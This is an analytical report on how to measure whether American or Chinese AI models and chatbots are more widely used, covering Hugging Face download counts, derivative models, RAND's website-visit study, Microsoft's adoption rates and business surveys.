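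Quantized copies, which store a model's parameters less precisely so that it fits on a smaller machine, can inflate download counts further. Many of these copies use a file format called GGUF. Hugging Face counts every GGUF file separately, so a user who downloads a repository with ten of them adds ten downloads, though most users take only one file.

The counter also misses some downloads. In the forum thread *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, a developer found that no downloads were counted until the repository contained a dummy file of the expected type. The software company Software Mansion wrote a function, documented in *Function*, that only increments the counter for its own models. The company probably wanted to record real downloads that the counter would have missed, but a publisher could use the same method to inflate its total.

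Small models dominate the totals. Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion parameters have received 83 percent of downloads and those with more than 100 billion only 1 percent, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. The most downloaded model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, converts text into numbers for search and can't hold a conversation. Friedman, in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, found that it accounted for 9.1 percent of downloads among the 3,000 leading models in July 2026. A national share could move by nine points depending on whether an analyst includes this model and which country gets the credit.

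Download counts can differ greatly from use. For example, a bank might download a Chinese model once and have it answer 2 million requests a day for a year. A software company might test its code by downloading a small American model 50 times a day and sending it one request after each download.

| What the analyst counts | Bank's Chinese model | Software company's American model | Chinese share |
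|---|---|---|---|
| All downloads | 1 | 18,250 | 0.005% |
| One download per user per day | 1 | 365 | 0.3% |
| Organisations using the model | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Requests answered | 730 million | 18,250 | 99.998% |

Removing repeat downloads within a day barely reduces the error. The direction of the bias depends on which country's small models testers happen to use, so the error would favour China instead if the models' countries of origin were swapped.

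### The study that put China ahead

Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal records to remove some of this repetition. They studied weekly downloads from June 2020 to August 2025, counted at most one download of a model per user per day, and dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads. The remaining 851,000 of 1.88 million models accounted for 97.6 percent of downloads. Because automated systems keep fetching old models for years, they also counted only downloads made within a year of a model's creation.

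One study assigned each organisation to the country of its headquarters. For models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese organisations received 17.1 percent of downloads and American ones 15.8 percent, the first time China had passed the United States.

China's lead of 1.3 points is fragile because 57.6 percent of downloads were not assigned to any country. Models published by individual users, whom the researchers left unassigned to protect their privacy, had 33.8 percent of downloads, and those published by international or online groups had another 23.8 percent. One such group, lmstudio-community, had 16.4 percent, more than all American organisations combined. It mostly republishes other developers' models in quantized form. Assigning its downloads to the original developers' countries could widen China's lead or reverse it.

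The one-year limit on model age also affects the results. Meta released Llama 3.1, one of the most popular American open-weight models, in July 2024, so none of its downloads counted if the researchers applied their stated dates strictly. The limit also favours countries whose developers release new models often, and it leaves out businesses that keep using an older model because it works.

The study's public dashboard shows a much larger Chinese lead than the study itself, with 44.2 percent of downloads for China and 27.9 percent for the United States, according to The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*. Chinese models therefore have 58 percent more downloads than American ones on the dashboard, compared with 8 percent more in the study. The dashboard uses Hugging Face's public counts, which include repeat downloads. These probably explain much of the difference, since automated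 systems tend to fetch models from the original developer rather than from a hobbyist's copy. The dashboard assigns only about 21 percent of downloads to individuals and international groups. An article by Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) puts China's share above 45 percent, but it uses the same dashboard and so doesn't independently confirm the result.

### Download figures for 2026

In its spring 2026 report, Hugging Face (2026) attributed 41 percent of the past year's downloads to Chinese models. The American share was 36.5 percent, according to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*. These figures can't follow the same rules as the study's 17.1 and 15.8 percent, because they leave only 22.5 percent for everything else. Hugging Face may have excluded models without a country. Doing the same with the study's data would give 40 and 37 percent. Or it may have assigned adapted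 models to the country of the original, as it does in a chart described in Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"*. *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026), an August article about China winning the open-model race, used the 41 percent when the data was already about six months old.

*The ATOM Report*, by Lambert and Brand (2026), covers about 1,500 language models and excludes the search and image models that complicate the other counts. By March 2026 Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. China had 56 percent of the total and 62 percent of the downloads added over the previous year.

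The growth of China's lead may be overstated. Lambert and Brand removed unusual spikes from their data up to July 2025 but not from later months. Chinese models overtook American ones at almost exactly that point, so nearly all of the 428-million-download lead comes from unfiltered data. The lead also depends on Alibaba, whose Qwen models had 942 million downloads. Without them, China would be far behind the United States.

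Lambert and Brand also list the ten most downloaded models of each size as of May 2026. Adding up these downloads by the publisher's country gives the following shares:

| Parameters | Downloads of the top ten (millions) | Chinese | American | European |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 299 | 62% | 33% | 4% |
| 1–5 billion | 844 | 81% | 19% | 0% |
| 7–9 billion | 650 | 45% | 41% | 14% |
| 10–50 billion | 276 | 49% | 43% | 8% |
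| 50–100 billion | 87 | 45% | 55% | 0% |
| 100–250 billion | 78 | 25% | 48% | 27% |
| Over 250 billion | 119 | 79% | 21% | 0% |

Three quarters of China's lead in these lists comes from models with 1 to 5 billion parameters, which need little computing power and are convenient for automated tests. The Chinese lead among the largest models is stronger evidence of real use, because few people would download hundreds of gigabytes just to test their code. American models lead only in the two size classes between 50 and 250 billion parameters.

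To compare models of different sizes, Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 20 at 180 days after release, one of the best results they found, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1. A country can therefore lead in total downloads while another country's model is the most popular in its size class.

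Newer headlines often rely on likes, which users give by clicking a button. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026) reports that most of the most popular open models on Hugging Face are Chinese, and the popularity figures it quotes for individual models are likes. The AI Wire notes that earlier in the year, only one model was in the top 25 for both likes and downloads.

### What leaving out ModelScope does

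Hugging Face's figures exclude downloads from Alibaba's ModelScope, China's main model repository. ModelScope's users are presumably mostly in China and download mostly Chinese models, so leaving it out understates Chinese models' share of worldwide downloads. The omission affects estimates of their share outside China less, but Hugging Face's totals include some downloads from users in China, and the public counts don't separate them.

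Adding ModelScope's figures would create new problems, because the two platforms may count downloads differently and a developer may download the same model from both. Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's own total for Qwen as more than 3 billion downloads in six months, and compared it with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026. The Google and Meta figures cover only Hugging Face, while CCPIT, a Chinese trade promotion body, describes the 3 billion as a cumulative total across all platforms. CCPIT's description is more plausible, since Qwen had 154 million downloads on Hugging Face in February 2026, and six months at that rate would come to less than a billion.

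### Counting and assigning derivative models

Analysts also count derivatives, which are models that people make by training, quantizing or otherwise adapting an existing model. Uploaders name the original, or base model, in a tag. Making a derivative takes more effort than an automated download, so it is better evidence that a developer deliberately chose the base model.

Published counts of Qwen derivatives in 2026 range from roughly 100,000 to 300,000. In March, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000, or over 200,000 including every model with Qwen in its tags. By the end of July, its narrower count was 151,448, compared with 82,506 for Google and about 58,000 for Meta, according to figures quoted by Constellation Research. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, apparently across all platforms.

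Many derivatives involve little new work. Hugging Face found 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to the GGUF format, nearly a fifth of the July total if that total includes them. 凤凰网 reports that software agents create about one in seven new repositories of all kinds. Lambert and Brand exclude format conversions and models with five downloads or fewer, and still find that 70 percent of new derivatives in February 2026 had Chinese base models. Their figure is stronger evidence of a Chinese lead in derivatives than the raw counts are.

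*Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional advisory commission, argues that adoption of Chinese models leads to improvements, which lead to further adoption. It cites the number of models derived from Qwen as evidence. That count supports the claim that many developers build on Qwen, but it can't show that their work improves later Qwen models or that most of the derivatives have any users.

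A derivative model can be counted under the country of its publisher or of its base model. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026) reports a study of 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published between January and August 2026. All of them are Korean by publisher, but by base model 49.3 percent are Chinese, 35.9 percent American and 14.9 percent Korean. The choice also affects American figures, because most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. Counting by base model can also lower China's share. DeepSeek made one of its models by training Meta's Llama, and counting that model as American would raise the American share of the 50–100 billion parameter class from 55 to 60 percent.

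The base model's country is the better choice for measuring whose technology people build on, and the publisher's country is better for measuring who controls the finished product. Downloads of a quantized copy should always count toward the base model's country, because the publisher has changed only how the parameters are stored. For a model with substantial new training, an analyst should report both results rather than split the downloads between the countries by an arbitrary percentage.

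### From downloads to use

Lambert and Brand argue that other usage data correlates strongly with downloads and follows the same trends. Chinese models did gain on OpenRouter too, but individual model makers rank very differently on the two measures. Meta's Llama was second in cumulative downloads in March 2026, although it had dropped out of OpenRouter's monthly top ten open models by August 2025. Downloads are therefore better for tracking how developers' interest shifts between countries' models than for estimating how many requests each country's models answer.

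Download counts are poor evidence of where people use a model. Hugging Face finds that models are typically most popular in the region where they were developed, but the national shares reported in the press are based only on the developer's country. Even a count by the downloader's location could mislead, because a firm in Brazil may download a model to a rented server in Virginia.

A download also doesn't prove lasting dependence. Once the bank in the earlier example has a copy of the Chinese model, the developer can't switch it off, and the bank can replace it if a better one appears. The bank would depend on the developer mainly for new versions. To measure that dependence, an analyst would need to know how many organisations run each model in important systems and how much it would cost them to switch.

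## Comparing website visits and app use by country

Website visits are better evidence of where people use AI than downloads are. Analytics companies such as Similarweb and Semrush estimate each website's visits by country, so an analyst can compare visits to ChatGPT and DeepSeek in Kenya or Peru. Other trackers estimate how many people install and open an app. Both kinds of data mostly cover people who type questions into a chatbot, a group that hardly appears in token or download counts.

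### RAND's count of website visits

*U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, compares American and Chinese chatbots using Similarweb's monthly estimates of visits in 135 countries from April 2024 to August 2025. It covers seven American services, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and thirteen Chinese ones, including DeepSeek, Kimi and Doubao. It leaves out services with fewer than a million visits a month, because Similarweb's country data for these has many gaps. It also leaves out services from other countries, which received only 0.15 percent of visits.

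Visits to the chosen services grew from 2.4 billion to nearly 8.2 billion a month over the period. Chinese services had 136 million visits in December 2024, about 3 percent of the total. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and by February Chinese services had 763 million visits, or 13 percent. By August their share had fallen to about 6 percent, while American services had 93 percent.

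Chinese services' share of visits fell by more than half after February, from 13 to 6 percent, but their number of visits fell by only about a third. They still received about half a billion of the 8.2 billion visits, more than three times as many as in December 2024. Their share fell faster than their visits because American services grew from about 5 billion visits a month to 7.6 billion. If Chinese services had kept all their February visits, their share would still have dropped to 9 percent.

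The 6 percent is a share of visits from all countries, including China, so Chinese services' share of visits from other countries must be lower. *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2025), a World Bank study based on Semrush data, suggests that the difference is large for some services. Liu, Huang and Wang found that Doubao gets over 90 percent of its traffic from China and that DeepSeek has a third of its users in East Asia. But they warn that Semrush has little data on visitors who arrive through Baidu, the Chinese search engine, so subtracting China's visits from the total doesn't give a reliable figure for other countries.

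Wang and Siler-Evans of RAND also examined why people choose one country's chatbots over another's. Chinese developers charged a sixth to a quarter of American prices for API use, but all the main chatbots had free versions, so the difference didn't affect most visitors. The lower API prices may help explain why Chinese models do so much better on OpenRouter, where customers pay for every token. Chinese models had nearly caught up with American ones in the number of languages they support. Chinese embassies had made 401 announcements of AI cooperation and American embassies 304, but the researchers doubt that this influences ordinary users.

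Wang and Siler-Evans reject price, language and diplomacy as explanations, and conclude that Chinese chatbots spread once DeepSeek had nearly matched American quality. This is plausible, but they reach it mainly by elimination. R1's release received enormous publicity, and curiosity could also have produced a sudden rise followed by a partial fall.

### Testing the 6 percent against other evidence

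RAND's researchers consider their 6 percent figure roughly consistent with three others. The app tracker Sensor Tower found that DeepSeek had about a tenth as many downloads as ChatGPT and Gemini combined in June 2025, which would give it 9 percent of the three apps' total. OpenRouter put Chinese models at roughly 16 percent of tokens in August 2025, nearly three times RAND's figure. The third figure, an estimate of under 10 percent attributed to researchers at Tsinghua University, comes from an interview whose headline is about driverless cars. The three figures support the conclusion that Chinese services had a small minority of use, but not the specific figure of 6 percent.

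The study omits API use, self-hosting and apps. API use brought in about 28 percent of OpenAI's revenue and 85 percent of Anthropic's, so the omission is large, and the sample is mostly consumers. Leaving out self-hosting probably understates the Chinese share, because Chinese developers release more of their leading models openly. For reference, Wang and Siler-Evans cite figures from Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, that show American and Chinese models about level. They date the source to May 2024, but the comparison includes R1, which DeepSeek released eight months later, so either the date is wrong or someone later updated the page.

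RAND accepts that apps account for a meaningful share of use, but the two figures it gives make that share look small. About 15 percent of Claude's monthly users used its mobile app, and apps brought in about 11 percent of ChatGPT's revenue. Neither figure is a good guide to chatbots in general. Claude had only 18.9 million monthly users and was popular for office work and programming, which people mostly do on computers. The revenue figure leaves out people who use ChatGPT for free, about 98 percent of its users according to RAND, and subscribers who pay on the website and then use the app.

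Similarweb's own data points to much heavier app use. According to DataReportal's *Digital 2026*, more than 550 million people used ChatGPT's mobile app in August 2025, the last month of RAND's study, and close to 500 million devices visited its website. Some people did both, and a person who visited the site on a laptop and a phone counts as two devices. Even so, a study limited to websites misses roughly half the use of ChatGPT, the world's most popular chatbot.

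App use was also growing faster than website visits. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) notes that ChatGPT's web traffic grew about 1.5 times in the year to November 2025, while its weekly users roughly tripled. A shift from the website to the app would explain the difference. In September 2025, visits to AI websites were up 76 percent on a year earlier, while app sessions had increased fivefold, according to The Decoder's *Chatbots are now rivaling social networks*. RAND's figures for total growth are therefore probably too low.

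Leaving out apps could bias the Chinese share. If chatbot use is split evenly between the web and apps, the overall Chinese share is the average of the two. With 6 percent of web visits and the 9 percent of app use that Sensor Tower's downloads suggest, it would be 7.5 percent. With only 3 percent of app use, it would be 4.5 percent. Outside China, counting apps probably wouldn't overturn the American lead, but it could easily raise or lower the 6 percent Chinese figure by a quarter.

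App downloads are a rough measure of app use. Epoch AI reports that people downloaded ChatGPT's app 1.9 billion times between October 2024 and September 2025, but ChatGPT had only about 800 million weekly users near the end of that period. Many downloads must have come from people who changed phones, reinstalled the app or soon stopped using it. Monthly active users are a better measure where trackers provide them.

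### How far the picture has moved since August 2025

The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* reports later Similarweb figures, with AI websites averaging 9.5 billion visits a month between June 2025 and May 2026, 70 percent more than a year earlier. App downloads rose by 58 percent to 4.4 billion. These figures don't separate American from Chinese services.

ChatGPT's share of visits fell steadily, but this was not necessarily a loss for the United States, because most of the services that gained on it, including Gemini, Claude, Grok and Perplexity, are also American. Within the United States, DeepSeek's app had 23 percent fewer monthly users than a year before, while Claude's had more than four times as many and ChatGPT's nearly twice as many. This is good evidence that American consumers didn't move to DeepSeek, but the same may not be true in Africa or Russia,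 where DeepSeek had done best.

Dividing a later count of Chinese visits by RAND's total would be the wrong way to update RAND's share. The Decoder reports that Similarweb counted roughly 7 billion visits to AI websites in September 2025, but RAND used Similarweb data to count nearly 8.2 billion visits to only twenty services in August. The lists of websites may differ, or Similarweb may have revised its estimates. Liu and colleagues point out that Semrush also revises past figures when it changes its algorithms. To extend RAND's series, an analyst should download the data for every month again on a single day, using the same twenty services.

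Visits can also grow without any new users. In the Semrush data, ChatGPT's traffic rose by 113 percent in the year to April 2025 because it had 42 percent more users and each made 50 percent more visits. The average visit also became twice as long. If people use one country's chatbot for a quick question and another's for an hour, the two could have the same number of visits but very different amounts of use.

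### From country shares to a world share

In the RAND study, Chinese services had more than 20 percent of visits in 11 countries and more than 10 percent in 30 between January and August 2025. Their share rose in all 135 countries compared with 2024. It rose most in Russia and in parts of the Middle East, Africa and South America, and least in Europe, Australia, and East and South Asia.

Chinese services tended to have larger shares in poorer countries. The correlation between their share and GDP per capita was weak, at −0.25, which means that income can account for about 6 percent of the variation (the square of the correlation). The relationship remained after Wang and Siler-Evans controlled for each country's earlier Chinese share and its political freedom. In 2024 the correlation had been −0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero.

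Both the correlation and the count of 11 countries treat a small market as equal to a huge one. The same mistake is easy to make when calculating a world share. In RAND's data, Chinese services had 35.3 percent of visits in Yemen and 4.4 percent in the United States. The table combines these real shares with invented numbers of visits:

| Country | All visits a month (invented) | Chinese share | Chinese visits |
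|---|---|---|---|
| Yemen | 10 million | 35.3% | 3.5 million |
| United States | 1,500 million | 4.4% | 66 million |
| Both | 1,510 million | 4.6% | 69.5 million |

Averaging the two percentages gives 19.9 percent, more than four times the correct figure of 4.6 percent. The correct method is to multiply each country's share by its visits, add the results and divide by the total number of visits. To estimate a share of users, the analyst would replace visits with users in the same calculation.

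Real markets are nearly as unequal in size as the invented ones. Liu and colleagues found that high-income countries accounted for almost 60 percent of traffic to the 60 most visited AI tools in April 2025, and low-income countries for 0.2 percent. Even if every visit from low-income countries had gone to a Chinese service, China's world share would have risen by at most 0.2 percentage points. A Chinese lead in the poorest countries therefore has almost no effect on China's current world share, though it may matter in the future.

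### How Microsoft estimates the share of people who use AI

Weighting by users requires an estimate of how many people use AI in each country. Microsoft's adoption rates, which it calls AI User Share, can provide one. *Measuring AI Diffusion*, by Misra, Wang and colleagues, explains how Microsoft calculates these rates.

The calculation starts with telemetry from Windows computers, which records visits to a list of AI sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Microsoft includes only people with at least 90 minutes of recorded activity in a month. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), those 90 minutes need not involve AI.

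Many people refuse to share telemetry, especially in parts of Europe. If a country's sharing rate is below the world average, Microsoft mixes the country's result with the worldwide rate of AI use. For a country with half the average sharing rate, the two count equally. This prevents a small, unrepresentative sample from producing an extreme figure, but also makes these countries look more alike than they are.

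Microsoft then adjusts for people without a computer. It divides the number of active Windows devices by Windows' market share to estimate all PCs and tablets, then divides this estimate by the working-age population. It rescales the result so that the least equipped country gets 0.1 and a country at the 90th percentile gets 1. Microsoft also mentions an adjustment for internet access in its reports, but the formula in the paper has no separate term for it.

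The last adjustment adds mobile phones. Microsoft assumes that the ratio of mobile to desktop use is the same for AI as for the web in general, and takes that ratio from the analytics company StatCounter. It then subtracts the people it expects to use AI on both kinds of device, on the assumption that using one doesn't make using the other more likely. An invented country shows how the steps combine:

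| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI users among Windows users who share telemetry | Observed | 30% |
| Correction for half the average rate of sharing | Half of 30% plus half of a worldwide 20% | 25% |
| Adjustment for devices | 25% × 0.6 | 15% |
| Mobile users | 15% × 1.2 | 18% |
| All users, less the overlap | 15% + 18% − (15% × 18%) | 30.3% |

The final rate depends heavily on the mobile assumption. If people in this country used AI on phones only half as much as they used the rest of the web on phones, the mobile ratio would be 0.6 and the final rate 22.7 percent. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is hard to validate. They also group countries with too little data into regions, so many countries in Sub-Saharan Africa have identical rates.

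By this method, the rate of AI use in the United Arab Emirates rose from 70.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 73.3 percent in the second, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026) and the Emirati newspaper البيان's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026). IT之家 gave 70.1 percent for the second quarter, apparently repeating the first-quarter figure. The second-quarter rate was 28.8 percent in the group of richer countries that Microsoft calls the Global North and 16.2 percent in the Global South.

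Like all adoption rates, these don't show whose AI people use. They are also probably too low. Microsoft's worldwide rate of 18.8 percent implies about a billion users of all AI tools combined, but OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports more than a billion for ChatGPT alone. The totals may cover different periods, and OpenAI's includes people outside Microsoft's age range, but Microsoft's should also include people who use only Gemini, Doubao or another chatbot. In an Epoch AI poll of American voters in late 2025, more than half had used an AI tool in the previous week, about twice Microsoft's rate for the US in the second half of 2025.

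*How people are using GenAI chatbots* (Mollins, Descubes and colleagues, 2026), published by the OECD's AI policy site, divides Similarweb's estimate of visitors to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini by population in 37 countries. The average rose from 18 percent in January 2025 to 28 percent a year later. Across countries, the results had a correlation of 0.78 with Microsoft's and 0.63 with those of Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, so the three sources rank countries in a fairly similar order.

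The two estimates agree less well on the level of use. Mollins and colleagues found that 27 percent of people used a chatbot in late 2025, close to Microsoft's average of 30 percent for the same group of countries. But their figure is a share of the whole population, while Microsoft's is a share of people aged 15 to 64. If nine in ten users and 65 percent of the population are in that age group, 27 percent of everyone is about 37 percent of working-age people. That is higher than Microsoft's figure, even though Mollins and colleagues' count leaves out apps.

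### DeepSeek's share outside China

Microsoft has also published figures for a single supplier, DeepSeek. Its *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) maps DeepSeek's "market share", with 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek use is two to four times higher in Africa than in other regions. Use remained low in North America and Europe.

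The report doesn't explain how Microsoft calculated these shares, or whether they are shares of users, visits or time. They probably come from the same Windows telemetry as the adoption rates. If so, the most striking shares are the least reliable, because Misra and colleagues list Russia among the countries with limited telemetry. In much of Africa, where most people go online by phone, a share measured on Windows computers would cover a minority of users. If the figures are shares of users, they can't be compared directly with shares for other chatbots, because a person who uses both DeepSeek and ChatGPT would be counted in both.

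DeepSeek's shares are high in these countries partly because it is easier to access. Microsoft notes that American companies restrict their products or don't offer them in several of these countries, while DeepSeek's chatbot is free and needs no credit card. Microsoft also credits promotion by Chinese companies such as Huawei for DeepSeek's growth in Africa. The 56 percent share in Belarus is therefore good evidence that people use DeepSeek where American products are restricted or unavailable, but only weak evidence that they would choose it if both were available.

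Weighting makes the three countries outside China with the highest DeepSeek shares look much less important. Belarus, Cuba and Russia together have about 107 million people of working age. If they used AI at the worldwide rate of 16.3 percent that Microsoft estimated for late 2025, and if Microsoft's figures for DeepSeek's share are shares of users, they had nearly 8 million DeepSeek users, or about 0.9 percent of the world's AI users at the time.

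### VPNs and built-in assistants

A virtual private network, or VPN, sends a person's internet traffic through a server that may be in another country. Someone in Shanghai who reaches ChatGPT through a server in Tokyo appears to be in Japan. This doesn't change American services' share of world visits, because the visit still goes to an American service. But it makes American services look stronger in Japan and weaker in China than they are, and it leaves Chinese users in any estimate meant to exclude China.

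Liu and colleagues argue that the distortion is greatest in small economies because a modest number of foreign users can outnumber the local ones. Singapore may be an example. By the method of Mollins and colleagues, 63 percent of its population visited one of the three chatbots' websites in January 2026. If nearly all the visitors were of working age, about nine in ten working-age people would have visited, compared with Microsoft's estimate of 63.4 percent for the first quarter. VPN traffic and people who use several devices could explain part of the gap.

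AI that companies build into other products is a bigger omission. RAND's study includes the meta.ai website, but Meta also offers its assistant inside WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, and has claimed a billion monthly users for it. Epoch AI questions how many of them chose to use it, since a person may open the assistant once by accident. Microsoft's adoption rate also leaves out AI features in office software and company systems, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026).

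AI summaries in search results could outnumber visits to all the chatbots combined. Similarweb estimates that Google shows AI summaries in nearly four in ten American searches, The Next Web reports. RAND's researchers note that Google had about 100 billion visits in May 2025, against 7.8 billion for the twenty chatbot services. If one in ten of Google's visits had included an AI summary, that would have added 10 billion uses of American services and cut Chinese services' share that month from about 8 percent to 3.5 percent. A complete count would also have to include AI in Chinese search engines and messaging apps. Many people would also hesitate to count an unrequested summary as equal to a conversation with a chatbot.

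Phone makers also preinstall assistants, which owners can use without visiting a website or downloading anything. Chinese brands sell many of the phones in Africa and South Asia, so website data may understate the use of Chinese AI there. But most of those phones run Google's Android and may also come with Gemini. A Chinese company's assistant may also use an American model, in which case the application and the model belong to different countries.

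### What suppliers publish about their own users

AI companies can measure use of their own products directly instead of estimating visits. In August 2026, OpenAI began publishing country data on ChatGPT, ranking 144 countries by messages sent per person. Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica rose most in the second quarter. The data covers accounts that individuals manage, including paid ones, but excludes company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) says the data therefore probably underrepresents business and technical use.

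The rankings are more precise than any outside estimate of ChatGPT use, but they can't be turned into national shares. The country in tenth place might send almost as many messages per person as the one in ninth, or only half as many. A country can also fall in the ranking while its use grows, if use grows faster in other countries.

The greater problem is that one company's records don't cover its competitors. A country could rank low for ChatGPT use because its people use little AI or because they prefer another company's. OpenAI also leaves out countries where it doesn't operate, which are likely where DeepSeek's share is highest. Anthropic's similar index for Claude divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. Combining the two companies' data would better show where people use American chatbots, but it would still leave out the use of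 Chinese ones.

Supplier figures are most useful for checking outside estimates. Epoch AI wrote in December 2025 that India had more than twice as many ChatGPT users as the United States. Two months later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said India had 100 million weekly users, second to the United States, according to TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI's Second-Largest Market* (2026). Epoch AI's own poll fits Altman's account better, since it found that 35 percent of registered American voters had used ChatGPT in the past week. That is about 60 million people, not counting those who aren't registered. Epoch AI's claim about India may rest on app data, which would miss Americans who use ChatGPT only in a browser.

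## Using surveys of companies and individuals

Website data misses much of the AI use at work, such as a coding assistant that engineers reach through an API or a model inside a company's accounting software. Researchers can ask companies about such use directly. They can calculate an adoption rate by asking whether companies use AI. To estimate suppliers' shares, they also need to ask whose AI companies use and how much they use it, in hours, requests or dollars. Most surveys cover only whether companies use AI, so they can't show whether American or Chinese suppliers are ahead.

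Even the adoption rate is hard to measure. Between November 2025 and January 2026, one survey found that 18 percent of US businesses used AI and another found 78 percent.

### What the official surveys ask

The 18 percent comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every two weeks. Its sample of about 1.2 million businesses represents all American employers except farms, according to the bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). Each business receives the questionnaire once every twelve weeks.

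Until November 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. It then changed this to "any of its business functions". The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) shows that the measured rate jumped from about 10 to 17 percent, because companies could now count AI they used in marketing, administration or finance. Under the new wording, the rate had reached 24.6 percent by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) averages the six latest surveys by company size and gets 40.7 percent for companies with at least 250 employees, but 21 to 24 percent for those with fewer than 50.

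Some people at the Bureau disliked the change. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* reports that an unnamed Census economist thought the change wasn't worth losing the record of growth from 2023 to 2025. Ramp, an American company that provides corporate payment cards, supports the broader question.

The wording changed again on October 19, 2026, when an executive order led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The new question defines this as what was formerly called AI, but more businesses answered "do not know" afterwards, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026). If some of these businesses would have answered yes to the old question, the measured rate of AI use will be too low compared with earlier months.

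Eurostat coordinates a survey of businesses with at least 10 employees in 32 countries. Businesses report whether they use any of eight listed technologies, such as speech recognition and text generation, for any purpose. In 2025, 20 percent of EU businesses used at least one, ranging from 5.2 percent in Romania to 42 percent in Denmark, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*.

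Europe's 20 percent counts businesses that use AI for any purpose, while the old American figure counts only those that use it to produce goods or services, so comparing the two would be misleading. In early 2025 about 7 percent of US businesses used AI for production. The EU figure for production was only about 4 percent. Economists at the St. Louis Fed applied the European ratio between the two measures to the United States and predicted that 34 percent of American businesses used AI for any purpose, which would put the country near the top of the European ranking.

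The Bureau got only 17 percent with its new question, half the prediction. The economists suspect that respondents think of fewer uses when asked one general question than when given a list of eight technologies. They may be right, since the Bureau found higher rates when it asked about more technologies and business functions. But American companies may also use AI for production unusually often compared with other purposes, in which case the European ratio doesn't apply to them.

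### Why consultancies and executives report higher rates

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), by the consultancy McKinsey, reports that 89 percent of organisations regularly use AI in at least one business function, based on 1,719 survey respondents. According to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), the respondents come from 97 countries, and McKinsey weights their answers by each country's contribution to world GDP. Only a tiny fraction of the world's businesses have more than $1 billion in revenue, but 36 percent of the respondents work for organisations that large, according to Benaich, who invests in AI companies.

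McKinsey sells advice on using AI, so it benefits if companies believe that nearly all their competitors already use it. But its sample explains much of the high rate of use it reports, so there is no need to suspect manipulation. At least 1,490 of the respondents use AI in their own work, and 72 percent of those are executives or senior managers. People who use AI are also probably more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it. McKinsey has changed its definition of use several times since 2017, so its figures from different years aren't directly comparable.

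A survey by central banks and universities avoids some of these problems. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) questioned nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of companies use AI. The rate was 78 percent in the United States and 59 percent in Australia, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*.

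| Survey | Who answers | What counts as use | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, November 2025 to January 2026 | US employers of every size | Use in any business function in the last two weeks | 18% |
| Eurostat, 2025 | EU businesses with at least 10 employees | Use of any of eight listed technologies | 20% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, November 2025 to January 2026 | Senior executives in four countries | Any current use | 69% (US 78%) |
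| Tinkoff and colleagues, May to June 2026 | Mostly executives and managers in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | 89% |

Part of the difference comes from how surveys weight companies. Counting every company equally gives a bakery with three employees the same weight as Walmart. Weighting companies by employment raises the Census Bureau's figure from 18 percent to 32 percent, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). The higher figure is the share of workers whose employer uses AI, whether or not they use it themselves.

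Weighting by employment closes only 14 points of the 60-point gap between the two American results, although the St. Louis Fed's economists attribute much of the higher rate in the executive survey to weighting. Differences in the wording of the questions and in who answers them probably explain most of the rest. An executive who drafts emails with ChatGPT may well answer yes for the whole company, and an office manager who fills in the government's form may not know what the engineers use.

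Use can also be very light even where the adoption rate is high. More than two thirds of the executives in the four-country survey regularly used AI, but their average use was only 1.5 hours a week.

The official surveys are better for measuring the share of companies that use AI, because they cover small businesses and have far larger samples. The employment-weighted rate is more useful for judging how much of the economy AI reaches.

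### Investors' surveys of suppliers

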